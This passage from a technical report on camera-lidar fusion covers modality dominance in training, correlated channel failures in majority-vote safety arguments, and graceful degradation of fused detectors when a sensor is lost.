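The essay also overstates how slowly large models improve in practice. It cites the Chinchilla study of language models as evidence that error falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent below 0.1, so that a hundredfold improvement would take 10²⁰ times more data. Shukor and colleagues list Chinchilla's fitted exponent for data as 0.285. With that exponent, a hundredfold cut in the part of the loss that more data can remove takes about ten million times more data, which is still enormous but smaller than the essay's figure by a factor of ten trillion.

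### Joining the streams early or late in the network

The theory of unimodal bias examines how the depth at which streams join affects the dominance of one stream over another. It deals with deep linear networks, which have several layers but only multiply and add. These networks are simple enough to solve exactly, but their training still goes through many of the same stages as that of ordinary networks.

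A simple example is a network that predicts y from one lidar reading and one camera reading, each scaled to a variance of 1. Suppose y has a correlation of 0.8 with the lidar reading and 0.5 with the camera reading, and the two readings have a correlation of 0.4. The network multiplies each reading by two weights of its own and adds the results. All the weights start close to zero.

A sensor's weights grow exponentially, at a rate equal to the covariance between its input and the remaining error. The lidar's weights grow at a rate of 0.8 and the camera's at 0.5, so the lidar's become large first. The network then predicts 0.8 times the lidar value. The covariance between the camera and the error that remains is only 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.18, so the growth of the camera's weights, which are still tiny, slows by almost two-thirds. Writing s for the initial rates and s′ for the camera's reduced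 rate, the ratio of the two learning times is

t(camera) / t(lidar) = 1 + (s(lidar) − s(camera)) / s′(camera) = 1 + 0.3 / 0.18 ≈ 2.7.

The interval between the two times is the unimodal phase, when the network effectively uses one sensor. If the sensors were uncorrelated, the ratio would be only 1.6. Redundant sensors are correlated because they observe the same pedestrian, so they tend to have longer unimodal phases. The rates are covariances, so they also depend on the scale of the inputs, and the network can learn a less informative sensor first just because its values are larger.

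If the streams join in the first layer and share the second weight, both sensors' input weights grow through that shared weight. They become large together, in the proportion 0.8 to 0.5, with no separate delay for the camera. With more separate layers before the join, the delay is longer because a whole chain of tiny weights has to grow for the second sensor. In a network with more parameters than its training data can determine, the delay can become permanent. The network fits the training examples, including their noise, through the first sensor, and no error remains from which it could learn to use the second.

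In this theory, early fusion is the safest design for joint training, and intermediate fusion with one shared loss is the riskiest. Separate training avoids the problem because the sensors don't share an error signal. But the theory describes linear networks, which can't learn the three-way product in Mobileye's model at any depth. Joining streams early removes the delay caused by separate layers, but the network still has to learn a complicated signal.

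### Evidence from vision-language models

The largest experiments on early and late joining use images and text. The "late fusion" in these experiments is intermediate fusion in this report's terms, so none of them includes a system that makes a separate decision for each modality.

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models from scratch, some with an image encoder (late fusion) and some without (early fusion). As computing power increased, the loss fell at almost the same rate in both designs, with exponents of −0.0492 for early fusion and −0.0494 for late fusion. Early fusion did slightly better in small models and needed fewer parameters for the same computing budget. After further training on question answering, models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6% accuracy with early fusion and 46.8% with late fusion. Late fusion therefore had no advantage when both designs were trained from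 scratch. The researchers measured overall loss and accuracy but did not test how much each model relied on the image.

A follow-up paper, *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), compared models that had a pretrained image encoder with models that received raw image patches. The two types were nearly equal on text. On images and text together, the models without an encoder needed about 1.6 times as much computation at the largest budget tested. The gap was shrinking, and the fitted curves predict that it will close at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a thousandth of what a recent flagship model takes to train. For tasks that depend on fine perception, such as describing photographs, the predicted crossing requires much more computation.

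These models also went through something like a unimodal phase. Without an encoder, the loss on images and text fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. In one middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of attention on image patches rose from 0.22 before the drop to 0.65 after it. Chen, Ni and colleagues suggest that image patches get an error signal only when the text uses them, and that at first they contain nothing useful. A pretrained encoder avoids this stage. The phase ended without intervention, so a slow start on images need not leave text permanently dominant.

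The order of training also matters. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) kept the design and the total amount of data fixed and varied when they added images during training. They use "early fusion" and "late fusion" to refer to this timing. The table shows the losses for three of their schedules with a 1-billion-parameter model, where lower is better.

| Training schedule | Caption loss | Text loss | Score on MME, an image-question test |
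|---|---|---|---|
| Images and text mixed from the start | 0.966 | 3.03 | 0.706 |
| Three-quarters of the text first, then a mixture | 0.903 | 3.16 | 0.709 |
| All the text first, then only images with captions | 0.871 | 5.85 | 0.684 |

Leaving the images until last improved the caption loss but ruined the model's ability to handle text, and the better caption loss didn't lead to better answers about images. The advantage in caption loss also shrank with model size, from 0.159 in a 300-million-parameter model to 0.095 in this one. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from Meta's FAIR laboratory, also favours joint training from the start. It reports "vision laziness" in models that receive images late, meaning that their visual parts improve less and they rely on their existing knowledge of language.

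Mixing images and text from the start of training modestly increases the computation a model needs to learn text. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, models trained with one image-and-text token for every ten text-only tokens needed an estimated 4.7% more computation to match a text-only model's loss on text. With three for every ten, they needed 16.9% more.

These results are evidence against the idea that joint training generally fails to learn a harder modality. They are weaker evidence about cars, because two sensors on a car can measure the same distance, unlike a caption and a photograph, and because a good average loss can hide the rare cases in which the second sensor is needed.

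### Training remedies

The most direct remedy gives each sensor its own loss. Gong and colleagues train with the sum

L = CE(fused) + CE(sensor 1) + CE(sensor 2) + λ · G,

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The two middle terms keep teaching each branch after the fused output is already right. The last term, G, uses the branch that is more reliable on a given example to teach the other which wrong answers to rule out, and λ sets its strength. It leaves the right answer alone, because forcing a weak branch to copy a strong one can erase cases that only the weak branch got right. Gong and colleagues choose the teacher afresh for each example, since the dominant modality can change from one to the next.

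Pretraining also helps, because a branch that already produces useful features doesn't have to learn them from a fading error signal. Liang and colleagues' BEVFusion uses this approach. However, *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) concludes that networks pretrained on one modality, with others added later, fail to learn information that exists only in the combination. In its experiments with stereo and multi-view images, where both inputs were equally informative, early training had a lasting effect on how well networks combined them. Pretraining therefore protects what each sensor can contribute alone, but it may limit what the model learns from combining them.

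Rebalancing methods keep joint training but change how strongly each branch learns. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes several. OGM-GE weakens the dominant modality's updates, while ReconBoost updates the modalities in turn. Burenko and Vetrov reran six such methods on a clean split of CREMA-D because several earlier evaluations had leaked test data into training, which inflated their scores. The table shows five of the six.

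| Training method | Accuracy on CREMA-D (%) |
|---|---|
| Joint training, no correction | 56.7 |
| OGM-GE, weaker updates for the dominant modality | 56.7 |
| InfoReg, extra penalty terms in the loss | 59.7 |
| MMPareto, adjusted updates and loss | 61.2 |
| ReconBoost, modalities updated in turn | 61.7 |
| AUG, based on boosting | 65.0 |
| Two video networks, outputs averaged | 62.8 |
| One audio and one video network, trained separately, outputs averaged | 71.1 |

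Only AUG and LFM (the sixth method, at 63.2%) beat a pair of networks that received no sound. Late fusion, here meaning separate training followed by averaging, beat all six methods with about the same number of parameters. Its accuracy varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, but its lead over AUG was about twice that.

Separate training didn't give better results on every dataset. On CMU-MOSEI, a set of video clips labelled as positive or negative in sentiment, one network each for text, sound and video averaged 77.2%, while an ensemble of jointly trained networks reached 80.0% and three text networks reached 80.7%. Text carries most of the useful information in this dataset, so forcing the modalities to contribute equally hurts performance. *Before Fusion, Ask What to Keep* (2026) cites a similar argument, made for a method called ARL, that perfect balance between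 modalities is not always the best target. At night, for example, it makes sense for a car to rely more on its lidar than on its camera, provided the camera branch has learned enough to help when the lidar detects little.

Joint training also beat the separately trained ensembles on Hateful Memes, a test built so that the answer depends on the picture and the caption together. Networks trained on one modality reached 51.4% with images and 71.3% with text, while the joint network reached 72.4%. But its lead over text alone is only about one point, and Burenko and Vetrov could not tell whether it had learned to combine images and text or whether the images had merely slowed its overfitting to the text.

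## How independent the sensors' errors are

In theory, late fusion can be very reliable because small failure probabilities multiply. If a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss a hazard once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Training the channels separately removes one source of shared errors, but both still operate in the same fog and may have learned from the same labels.

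### Three channels and a vote

Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once in a million hours. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) want an automated car to reduce that probability a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁹ per hour. Demonstrating that rate from recordings alone would take more than 10⁹ hours of driving, or a year's driving by 3.3 million cars. They propose to reach the target with three independently developed channels, each based on a different technology.

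Three channels each classify the current situation as safe or dangerous, and a majority vote determines the result. Here, a miss is a dangerous situation that a channel classifies as safe, and a ghost is a safe situation that it classifies as dangerous. Overlooking a pedestrian on a distant pavement therefore doesn't count as a miss.

The argument allows for some dependence between the channels. If e₁ and e₂ are misses by two of them, it assumes that

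P(e₁ and e₂) ≤ c · P(e₁) · P(e₂).

The dependence factor c compares how often two channels fail together with how often they would if their failures were independent. It equals 1 when the failures are independent, is higher when the channels tend to fail together, and is lower when they tend to fail at different times.

The vote misses a danger only if at least two of the three channels miss it. The three channels form three pairs, and the probability that at least one pair misses the danger is at most the sum of the pairs' probabilities. If each channel misses with probability at most p, each pair misses with probability at most cp², so the vote misses with probability at most 3cp². The same bound holds for ghosts, so the probability that the vote misses a danger or reports a ghost is at most 6cp².

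With c = 1 and p = 10⁻⁵, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. Engineers then only need to show that each channel fails less than once in 10⁵ hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 10⁵ examples can replace 10⁹, which is 10,000 times fewer. Mobileye still uses this reasoning. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz extend it to questions without a yes-or-no answer by using a rule with a primary, a guardian and a fallback system.

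The figure of 10⁵ is slightly optimistic even if the channels are independent, though this matters far less than the value of c. A channel that fails once in 10⁵ hours on average has a 37% chance of running for 10⁵ hours without a failure. A failure-free record of that length therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that p is below about 3 × 10⁻⁵, which makes the bound 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. Tripling the data fixes this, and the saving remains enormous.

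### How small c has to be

At p = 10⁻⁵, the bound stays below 10⁻⁹ only if c is at most about 1.7. c reaches its maximum of 1/p, or 100,000, when two channels always fail together.

The product cp is the probability that one channel fails given that another has failed. If one in every 1,000 camera failures coincides with a lidar failure, c is 100, even though the dependence seems slight. If the other pairs are equally dependent, the bound rises to 6 × 10⁻⁸, sixty times the target. With no assumption about c, a majority vote can miss with probability up to 1.5p, which is worse than a single channel. The probability reaches 1.5p when every failure affects exactly two of the three channels.

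Measuring c directly would take more data than testing the complete voting system. A value of 1.7 means that a given pair of channels fails together less than 1.7 times in 10¹⁰ hours. Even a weak test of that rate would take about 6 × 10⁹ hours of recordings, while testing the complete system would take 10⁹ hours.

Butler and Finelli made this objection to voting among separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991). One of their examples uses the same failure rate, 10⁻⁵ per hour for each program, so independence would put coincident failures at around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a team that tested for 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of seeing no coincident failures. The team might then be tempted to assume independence, although c would be about 1,000. Butler and Finelli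 conclude that experiments can refute independence in fairly unreliable systems but cannot confirm it in extremely reliable ones.

A common cause is one event or flaw that makes several channels fail together. Suppose a fault in a shared clock disables all three channels with probability 10⁻⁷ per hour, and each channel also fails independently with probability p per hour. The vote then fails with probability of about 10⁻⁷ + 3p² per hour. At p = 10⁻⁵ the second term is only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the clock accounts for nearly all the risk. Making each channel ten times more reliable shrinks the second term a hundredfold but leaves the first unchanged. Adding two more channels that use the same clock doesn't reduce the first term either.

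In this example, c is about 1 + 10⁻⁷/p². As the channels improve from p = 10⁻⁵ to p = 10⁻⁶, c rises from about 1,000 to about 100,000 because the shared fault accounts for a larger fraction of the remaining failures. A value of c therefore applies only to a particular pair of channels at a particular failure rate, and can't be reused for better versions of the same sensors.

### What makes channels fail together

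Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the physics of the sensors to argue that their errors are nearly independent. Radar works well in bad weather but may react to irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Although camera and lidar both perform poorly in fog, heavy rain and snow, the researchers expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to detect ghosts (objects that aren't there), because its pulses reflect off particles in the air. Since the argument treats misses and ghosts separately, each kind of error could still be nearly independent between the two sensors. They add that a lidar detecting danger everywhere would make the car drive slowly, which would make an unnecessary emergency stop less dangerous.

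The argument about ghosts is plausible but incomplete, because fog also weakens the pulses that return from a real pedestrian. The lidar can then miss the same person the camera misses.

Two channels that fail independently in each kind of weather still do not fail independently overall if the same weather makes both more likely to fail. Suppose 1% of driving hours are foggy, and each channel is 100 times as likely to fail in fog as in clear air. If q is a channel's failure probability in clear air, its average failure probability is 0.99q + 0.01 × 100q = 1.99q. The average probability that both channels fail together is 0.99q² + 0.01 × (100q)² = 100.99q². Dividing this by (1.99q)² gives c ≈ 25. At p = 10⁻⁵, the bound is then about fifteen times the target, even though one channel's failure in fog does not change the probability that the other fails in fog.

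More generally, if both channels have the same failure probability in any given condition, with mean μ and standard deviation σ across conditions, then c = 1 + (σ/μ)². So c exceeds 1 whenever some conditions are harder than others for both channels.

Occlusion can make several sensors miss the same object even when none of them is faulty. A parked van can hide a child from a camera and a lidar that sit close together on the roof, and a vote between them does not help. Radar waves sometimes pass beneath a vehicle, so the radar may still detect the child, but a majority vote among the three sensors would overrule it.

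Sensors that share no physical weakness can still produce the same errors if their networks learn from the same labels. If annotators left people in wheelchairs out of the labels, every network trained on those labels could fail to detect them. Automatic labelling can spread such a mistake widely. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe software that labels recordings offline, using knowledge of what happened next, and a large teacher network that the networks in different products learn to imitate. If a camera channel and a lidar channel learn from the same automatic labels or the same teacher, one systematic error can affect both.

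The channels' measurements must also be aligned in time and space, so an error in a shared clock or calibration can affect several channels at once. If a workshop calibrates the camera and the lidar against the same misplaced target, both will put the pedestrian in the same wrong spot, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A shared map can cause similar errors. In the design that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe, a map helps convert camera detections into positions on the road. If the other channels use that map to decide whether a person is in the car's lane, an outdated entry can cause errors in all of them.

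Engineers can remove some of these links. Butler and Finelli accept that physical hardware faults may be nearly independent if the components have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding. They don't accept this for design errors, which come from human reasoning and follow no known physical law.

Engineers can also measure each known cause of failure separately. Failures in dense fog, for example, may be common enough to count in a few thousand hours of recordings, and engineers can weight the result by how often the car will drive in such fog. This takes far less driving than waiting for rare coincidences in ordinary traffic, but it only covers causes that someone has thought of.

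### Camera and lidar on the same objects

Detectors make enough errors on benchmarks to measure c, although their failure rates there are far above those in the safety argument. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector, StreamPETR, and a lidar-only detector, TransFusion-L, on the same nuScenes scenes. For each of 187,544 labelled objects, they recorded whether both detectors, only one or neither found it. They wanted to map where each sensor is reliable and did not calculate c, so the values below were calculated for this report from their percentages.

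Of all the objects, both detectors found 37.8%, only the camera found 8.6%, only the lidar found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%. The calculation takes three steps:

- The camera missed 22.4% + 31.2% = 53.6%, and the lidar missed 8.6% + 31.2% = 39.8%.
- If the misses were independent, both detectors would have missed 0.536 × 0.398 = 21.3% of objects.
- They actually missed 31.2% together, so c = 31.2 / 21.3 ≈ 1.46.

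The table repeats this for some of the categories and distances. Its last column gives the highest possible value of c, which is 1 divided by the larger of the two miss rates.

| Objects | Camera misses (%) | Lidar misses (%) | Both miss (%) | Both miss if independent (%) | c | Highest possible c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6 | 39.8 | 31.2 | 21.3 | 1.46 | 1.87 |
| Cars | 42.6 | 28.3 | 23.0 | 12.1 | 1.91 | 2.35 |
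| Pedestrians | 57.9 | 50.8 | 37.1 | 29.4 | 1.26 | 1.73 |
| Within 10 m | 18.7 | 15.6 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 1.78 | 5.35 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5 | 31.0 | 19.7 | 13.2 | 1.50 | 2.35 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1 | 42.9 | 35.2 | 26.6 | 1.32 | 1.61 |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1 | 62.1 | 58.3 | 47.9 | 1.22 | 1.30 |

In every row, the two detectors missed objects together more often than they would if their errors were independent. Distance explains some of the overall figure, because far objects are harder for both sensors to detect, but c stays above 1 within each distance band.

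The value of c falls with distance because both detectors miss so many distant objects that c has almost no room to rise. The fall does not mean that their errors become more independent. Beyond 50 metres, the camera detector missed 50% of the objects that the lidar detector found and 94% of those that the lidar detector missed. Within 10 metres, the figures were 16% and 33%, a much smaller gap.

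Improving one detector helps it find more of the objects that the other misses. Cao and colleagues also tried two weaker camera detectors with the same lidar detector. Their percentages imply that the weakest camera detector found about 13% of the pedestrians that the lidar detector missed, while StreamPETR found about 27%. But StreamPETR found 42% of pedestrians overall, so those the lidar detector missed were also harder than average for the camera to detect.

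These misses are very different from safety-critical failures. A detection counted only if its confidence passed 0.3 and its box overlapped the labelled box by more than 0.3 when seen from above. Overlap here is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For a pedestrian's box 60 centimetres square, a shift of about 32 centimetres along one side is enough to count as a miss. Many of the camera's misses are probably people it detected but placed slightly too near or too far. Others are distant or largely hidden objects that don't affect the car's next move. The data also leave out radar, ghosts and the effect of weather.

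The benchmark shows that these two detectors share difficulties, but it gives almost no information about whether c would be 2 or 2,000 for the rare failures that matter. At the benchmark's miss rates, c could not have exceeded 1.87, while at p = 10⁻⁵ it could reach 100,000. The benchmark therefore gives little support for using the overall value of 1.46 in the safety argument, where, with p = 10⁻⁵, it would put the bound at 8.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, just inside the target.

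### Programs written by separate people

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before anyone applied it to car sensors. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a vote among the outputs is meant to override any one team's mistakes. The idea dates from 1978. It has attracted new interest now that language models make extra versions cheap to write, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

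Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports on 27 programs written separately by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million new tests and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

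Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Some pairs were far more dependent than the average. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed all of those tests and 613 others. For this pair, c was about 1,070, the highest value possible at those failure rates. For another pair from the two universities, c was only 2.3. That pair had 52 shared failures, when about 22 would be expected if they failed independently.

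In the published counts, a single program failed on about 700 tests in a million on average. Calculations from those counts put the failures for a majority vote among three programs picked at random at about 37 in a million, which would have made the system about 19 times more reliable. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one test in a million.

The shared failures came from similar mistakes. Several programmers tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one point was zero, but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are difficult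 for everyone, and that ordinary testing may catch individual slips more readily than shared misunderstandings.

Knight and Leveson also list the limits of their experiment, which used students, one application and programs of no more than about 1,000 lines. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the same programs and concluded that small differences in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures.

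Camera and lidar channels have an advantage over these programs, which all received identical inputs. A pedestrian in a dark coat is hard for a camera to detect at dusk but not especially hard for a lidar. The advantage is smaller in the later stages of each channel, which estimate speeds, predict where people will walk and judge whether the situation is dangerous. Teams that work from the same definition of danger can misunderstand it in the same way. Knight and Leveson recommend against relying on chance to make versions different, and point out that hardware designers search for common failure modes and change their designs to remove them.

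### Two frozen sensors

Faulty sensors can outnumber working ones, which contributed to the crash of XL Airways Germany flight 888T on 27 November 2008. The Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. It had three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If that angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose lift, so the flight computers normally stop the pilots from exceeding a limit.

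David and Sartorius (2011), who took part in the investigation for the BEA, the French air accident authority, describe it in *Hands across the sea*. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed the newly painted aircraft with water and did not protect the sensors, although the procedure required it. Water entered two of them and froze during the flight. According to the BEA's official summary, *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet and stayed in the same position until the end of the flight. David and Sartorius add that the two sensors had stopped at identical values.

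Later, at about 4,000 feet, the crew slowed the aircraft to demonstrate that the protections worked, but the two matching values had disabled them. The third sensor was still working and set off the stall warning. The captain responded, but the automatic trim had already moved the horizontal stabiliser to its full nose-up position, and he lost control. The investigators also cite the improvised test and the crew's lack of training for such a flight as causes.

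David and Sartorius do not describe the voting logic, but a rule that accepts two matching sensors over a third would explain what happened. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 171411* describes such a rule in a later incident with another Airbus. Two angle-of-attack sensors wrongly reported 4.5 degrees, above the limit of 4.2 for that speed, and the computer lowered the nose. The computer rejected the third sensor's correct value because it treated two similar values as the right ones.

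The angle sensors on flight 888T were of the same kind, and the same wash exposed them to water. A camera, a lidar and a radar are less likely to all fail in the same way. But a vote on whether a pedestrian is present is more vulnerable in another respect. Two stuck angle sensors can outvote a third only if they stop at similar values, whereas two detectors that miss a pedestrian always give the same wrong output.

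### Shared wrong answers in language models

Two systems can fail the same multiple-choice question by choosing different wrong answers, so researchers can measure how often they make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

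Unlike c, this measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it describes how similar their mistakes are, not how often they fail together. It still shows that using models from different suppliers guarantees little diversity. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, as expected, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

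The result for accurate models resembles the clock example, in which c rose as the channels improved. Better models no longer make the easy mistakes, so their remaining errors may be mostly on questions that are hard for all of them. Some of these may also be errors in the answer key, in which case two models that both answer correctly appear to fail together.

Kim and colleagues also used one model to grade another. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Engineers face a similar problem if they use a lidar detector to label recordings and then test a camera detector against those labels. If both detectors miss a pedestrian, the labels omit that pedestrian, so the test doesn't count the error and the measured value of c is too low.

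## What happens when a sensor fails or degrades

Suppose a stone cracks the lidar's cover on the way to the crossing. The camera and radar still work, and a car built without lidar could probably detect the pedestrian. A fused detector can't keep its full accuracy without lidar, but it should degrade gracefully, meaning that it does about as well as a good detector built for only the remaining sensors.

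Many papers report the share of accuracy a system keeps after losing a sensor. This can mislead, because the share depends on how much the lost sensor contributed. A detector that loses half its accuracy may be doing as well as the remaining sensor allows, while one that keeps 84% may be doing worse than a detector that uses only the remaining sensor.

### Why losing the lidar can disable the camera

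*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) tests intermediate-fusion detectors with one sensor's data removed. Without lidar but with all six cameras working, both BEVFusion designs scored 0.0 mAP on nuScenes, while a camera-only detector scored 32.6. None of the seven standard fusion detectors in the comparison scored above 0.1 without lidar, but all seven scored at least 56 without cameras.

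Liang and colleagues' design collapses even though they first train its camera stream separately. That protects the camera features, but not the layers after the join, which learn from data that always include lidar. (Zhang and colleagues retrained the detectors under common settings, so their version may differ slightly from the original.)

When the lidar returns no points, its encoder fills its part of the bird's-eye-view grid with zeros or nearly constant values. The next layer combines these with the camera features, using weights that it learned from real lidar data. Consider one unit in that layer, with the output

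max(0, 1.0 × lidar + 0.3 × camera − 0.8),

where each input is 1 if that sensor's features indicate a pedestrian in the grid cell and 0 if they don't. When both sensors detect the pedestrian, the output is 0.5. With the lidar alone it is 0.2, which is weaker but still positive. With the camera alone the sum is −0.5, so the output is zero, and the later layers receive no sign of a pedestrian. The camera's evidence reached the grid, but training had set the unit's threshold for cells that also contain lidar evidence.

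Joint training tends to produce unequal weights like these because of modality dominance. A real network has many such units, and its convolutions mix neighbouring cells, so a disturbance in one part of the grid spreads. Corrupted data can instead contribute to false detections. If snowflakes reflect laser pulses and raise the lidar input to 1 in an empty cell, the unit outputs 0.2, which adds to the evidence for an object that isn't there.

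The camera stream may also depend directly on the lidar, because some networks use lidar measurements to place camera features on the grid. When Zhang and colleagues restricted their own redesigned network to its lidar-guided camera path, it also scored 0.0 without lidar.

Losing the camera does less harm than losing the lidar, because the lidar stream measures positions directly and doesn't need the images. Even so, the score of Liu and colleagues' BEVFusion fell from 66.9 to 56.2 when the images were blank. A lidar-only version scored 64.7 in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025). The two groups' set-ups differ slightly, but the gap of more than eight points suggests that feeding the network blank images is worse than having no camera at all.

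### A camera path that works without lidar

The usual remedy is modality dropout, which removes a sensor's input at random during training so that the model learns to work without it. Zhang and colleagues keep both inputs in 50% of training samples, substitute an empty point cloud in 25%, and substitute blank images in the other 25%. They took this split from CMT, the jointly trained network from the earlier comparison on rare objects.

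Dropout by itself worked poorly on Liu and colleagues' BEVFusion. The score without lidar rose only from 0.0 to 12.1, while the score with both sensors fell from 66.9 to 56.1. Zhang and colleagues therefore also changed the network. Their design, Grace-BEV, has two paths from the camera images to the grid: one uses lidar measurements as a guide, and the other estimates depth from the images alone. A small network called a router takes the average and maximum of the lidar features over the whole grid and computes a number α between 0 and 1. The camera features are then

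α × (lidar-guided features) + (1 − α) × (lidar-free features).

A gate then multiplies each element of the joined camera and lidar features by a separate learned value between 0 and 1, so the network can suppress damaged features before they reach the detection head. The additions make the network only about 3% larger.

The researchers first train the lidar-free path, starting from the weights of a trained camera-only detector. They then freeze the encoders and train the router and gate with dropout, so that these parts learn from stable features. Finally, they fine-tune everything together, still with dropout.

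The redesign raised three detectors' scores without lidar from 0.0 to between 32.8 and 34.7, and slightly improved their scores with both sensors. The redesigned version of Liu and colleagues' BEVFusion scored 32.8 without lidar, almost the same as the 32.6 of the camera-only detector that supplied its fallback. It scored 63.6 without the camera, close to Kumar and colleagues' lidar-only figure. By the definition above, it degrades gracefully when either sensor is lost, although its score without lidar is still less than half its score with both sensors.

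Grace-BEV's mAP score depended on how dropout was split between the sensors. Both sensors were present in half the training samples for every split tested.

| Samples without lidar | Samples without camera | Test with both sensors | Test without lidar | Test without camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 67.8 | 5.2 | 60.8 |
| 10% | 40% | 68.0 | 22.1 | 62.7 |
| 25% | 25% | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
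| 40% | 10% | 68.1 | 31.5 | 53.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 67.5 | 32.0 | 34.8 |

The top-row network's camera path came from a working camera-only detector, but the network still failed without lidar because the rest of it was never trained to use that path alone. In the bottom row, training with only one kind of sensor failure made the network perform worse under the other. It scored 34.8 without the camera, compared with 56.2 for the ordinary BEVFusion, which was trained without dropout.

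Zhang and colleagues also report that skipping the camera-only stage reduced the score without lidar to 2.1. But the same network scored only 23.4 with both sensors working. The whole training schedule lasts about seven passes through the data, so this network may not have trained for long enough.

### Why published results differ

*SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) averages the camera and lidar features when both are available. When one sensor is missing, the system skips the averaging and passes the other sensor's features straight to the later layers. During training, those layers process every scene three times, once with both sensors, once with lidar only and once with the camera only. Essl and colleagues compare the system with UniBEV, an earlier design for missing sensors that builds its grid features with an attention mechanism.

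*MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) combines eight frames over time, weights the sensors separately in each grid cell, and trains with a dropout rate of 15%. It keeps 67.3% of its mAP without lidar and 85.2% without cameras, and the last row below gives the corresponding scores. The rows for SB-BEVFusion and UniBEV come from Essl and colleagues, and the others from Zhang and colleagues.

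| Detector | Both sensors (mAP) | Without lidar | Without camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (Liu and colleagues) | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion (Liang and colleagues) | 68.1 | 0.0 | 57.3 |
| BEVFusion (Liu and colleagues) with dropout | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 20.0 | 64.5 |
| Grace-BEV, added to Liu and colleagues' BEVFusion | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 |
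| CMT | 69.7 | 37.8 | 61.0 |
| MambaFusion | 74.9 | 50.4 | 63.8 |

BEVFusion's collapse without lidar is well supported. Essl and colleagues trained their own copy of the model and measured 1.1 mAP without lidar and 56.4 without the camera, nearly the same scores that Zhang and colleagues measured.

SB-BEVFusion degrades gracefully when it loses the camera but not when it loses the lidar. One likely reason is that Essl and colleagues froze the encoders, so the camera stream could not adapt to working alone. UniBEV shows the opposite pattern. MambaFusion scores best without lidar, but Narayanan and colleagues give no result for a version trained on cameras alone, so it is unclear how much better that version would do. Without cameras, MambaFusion scores no higher than the plain lidar-only BEVFusion, despite its large lead when both sensors work.

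Results differ on whether training with missing sensors harms performance when all sensors work. BEVFusion lost almost 11 points in Zhang and colleagues' test, while SB-BEVFusion lost nothing, even though it was trained on each sensor alone more often. But Essl and colleagues built SB-BEVFusion from a fully trained BEVFusion, replacing the step that joins the features. CMT uses the same 50/25/25 split as Zhang and colleagues and does well in all three tests. The loss therefore seems to depend on the network and its training schedule, not just on sensor dropout.

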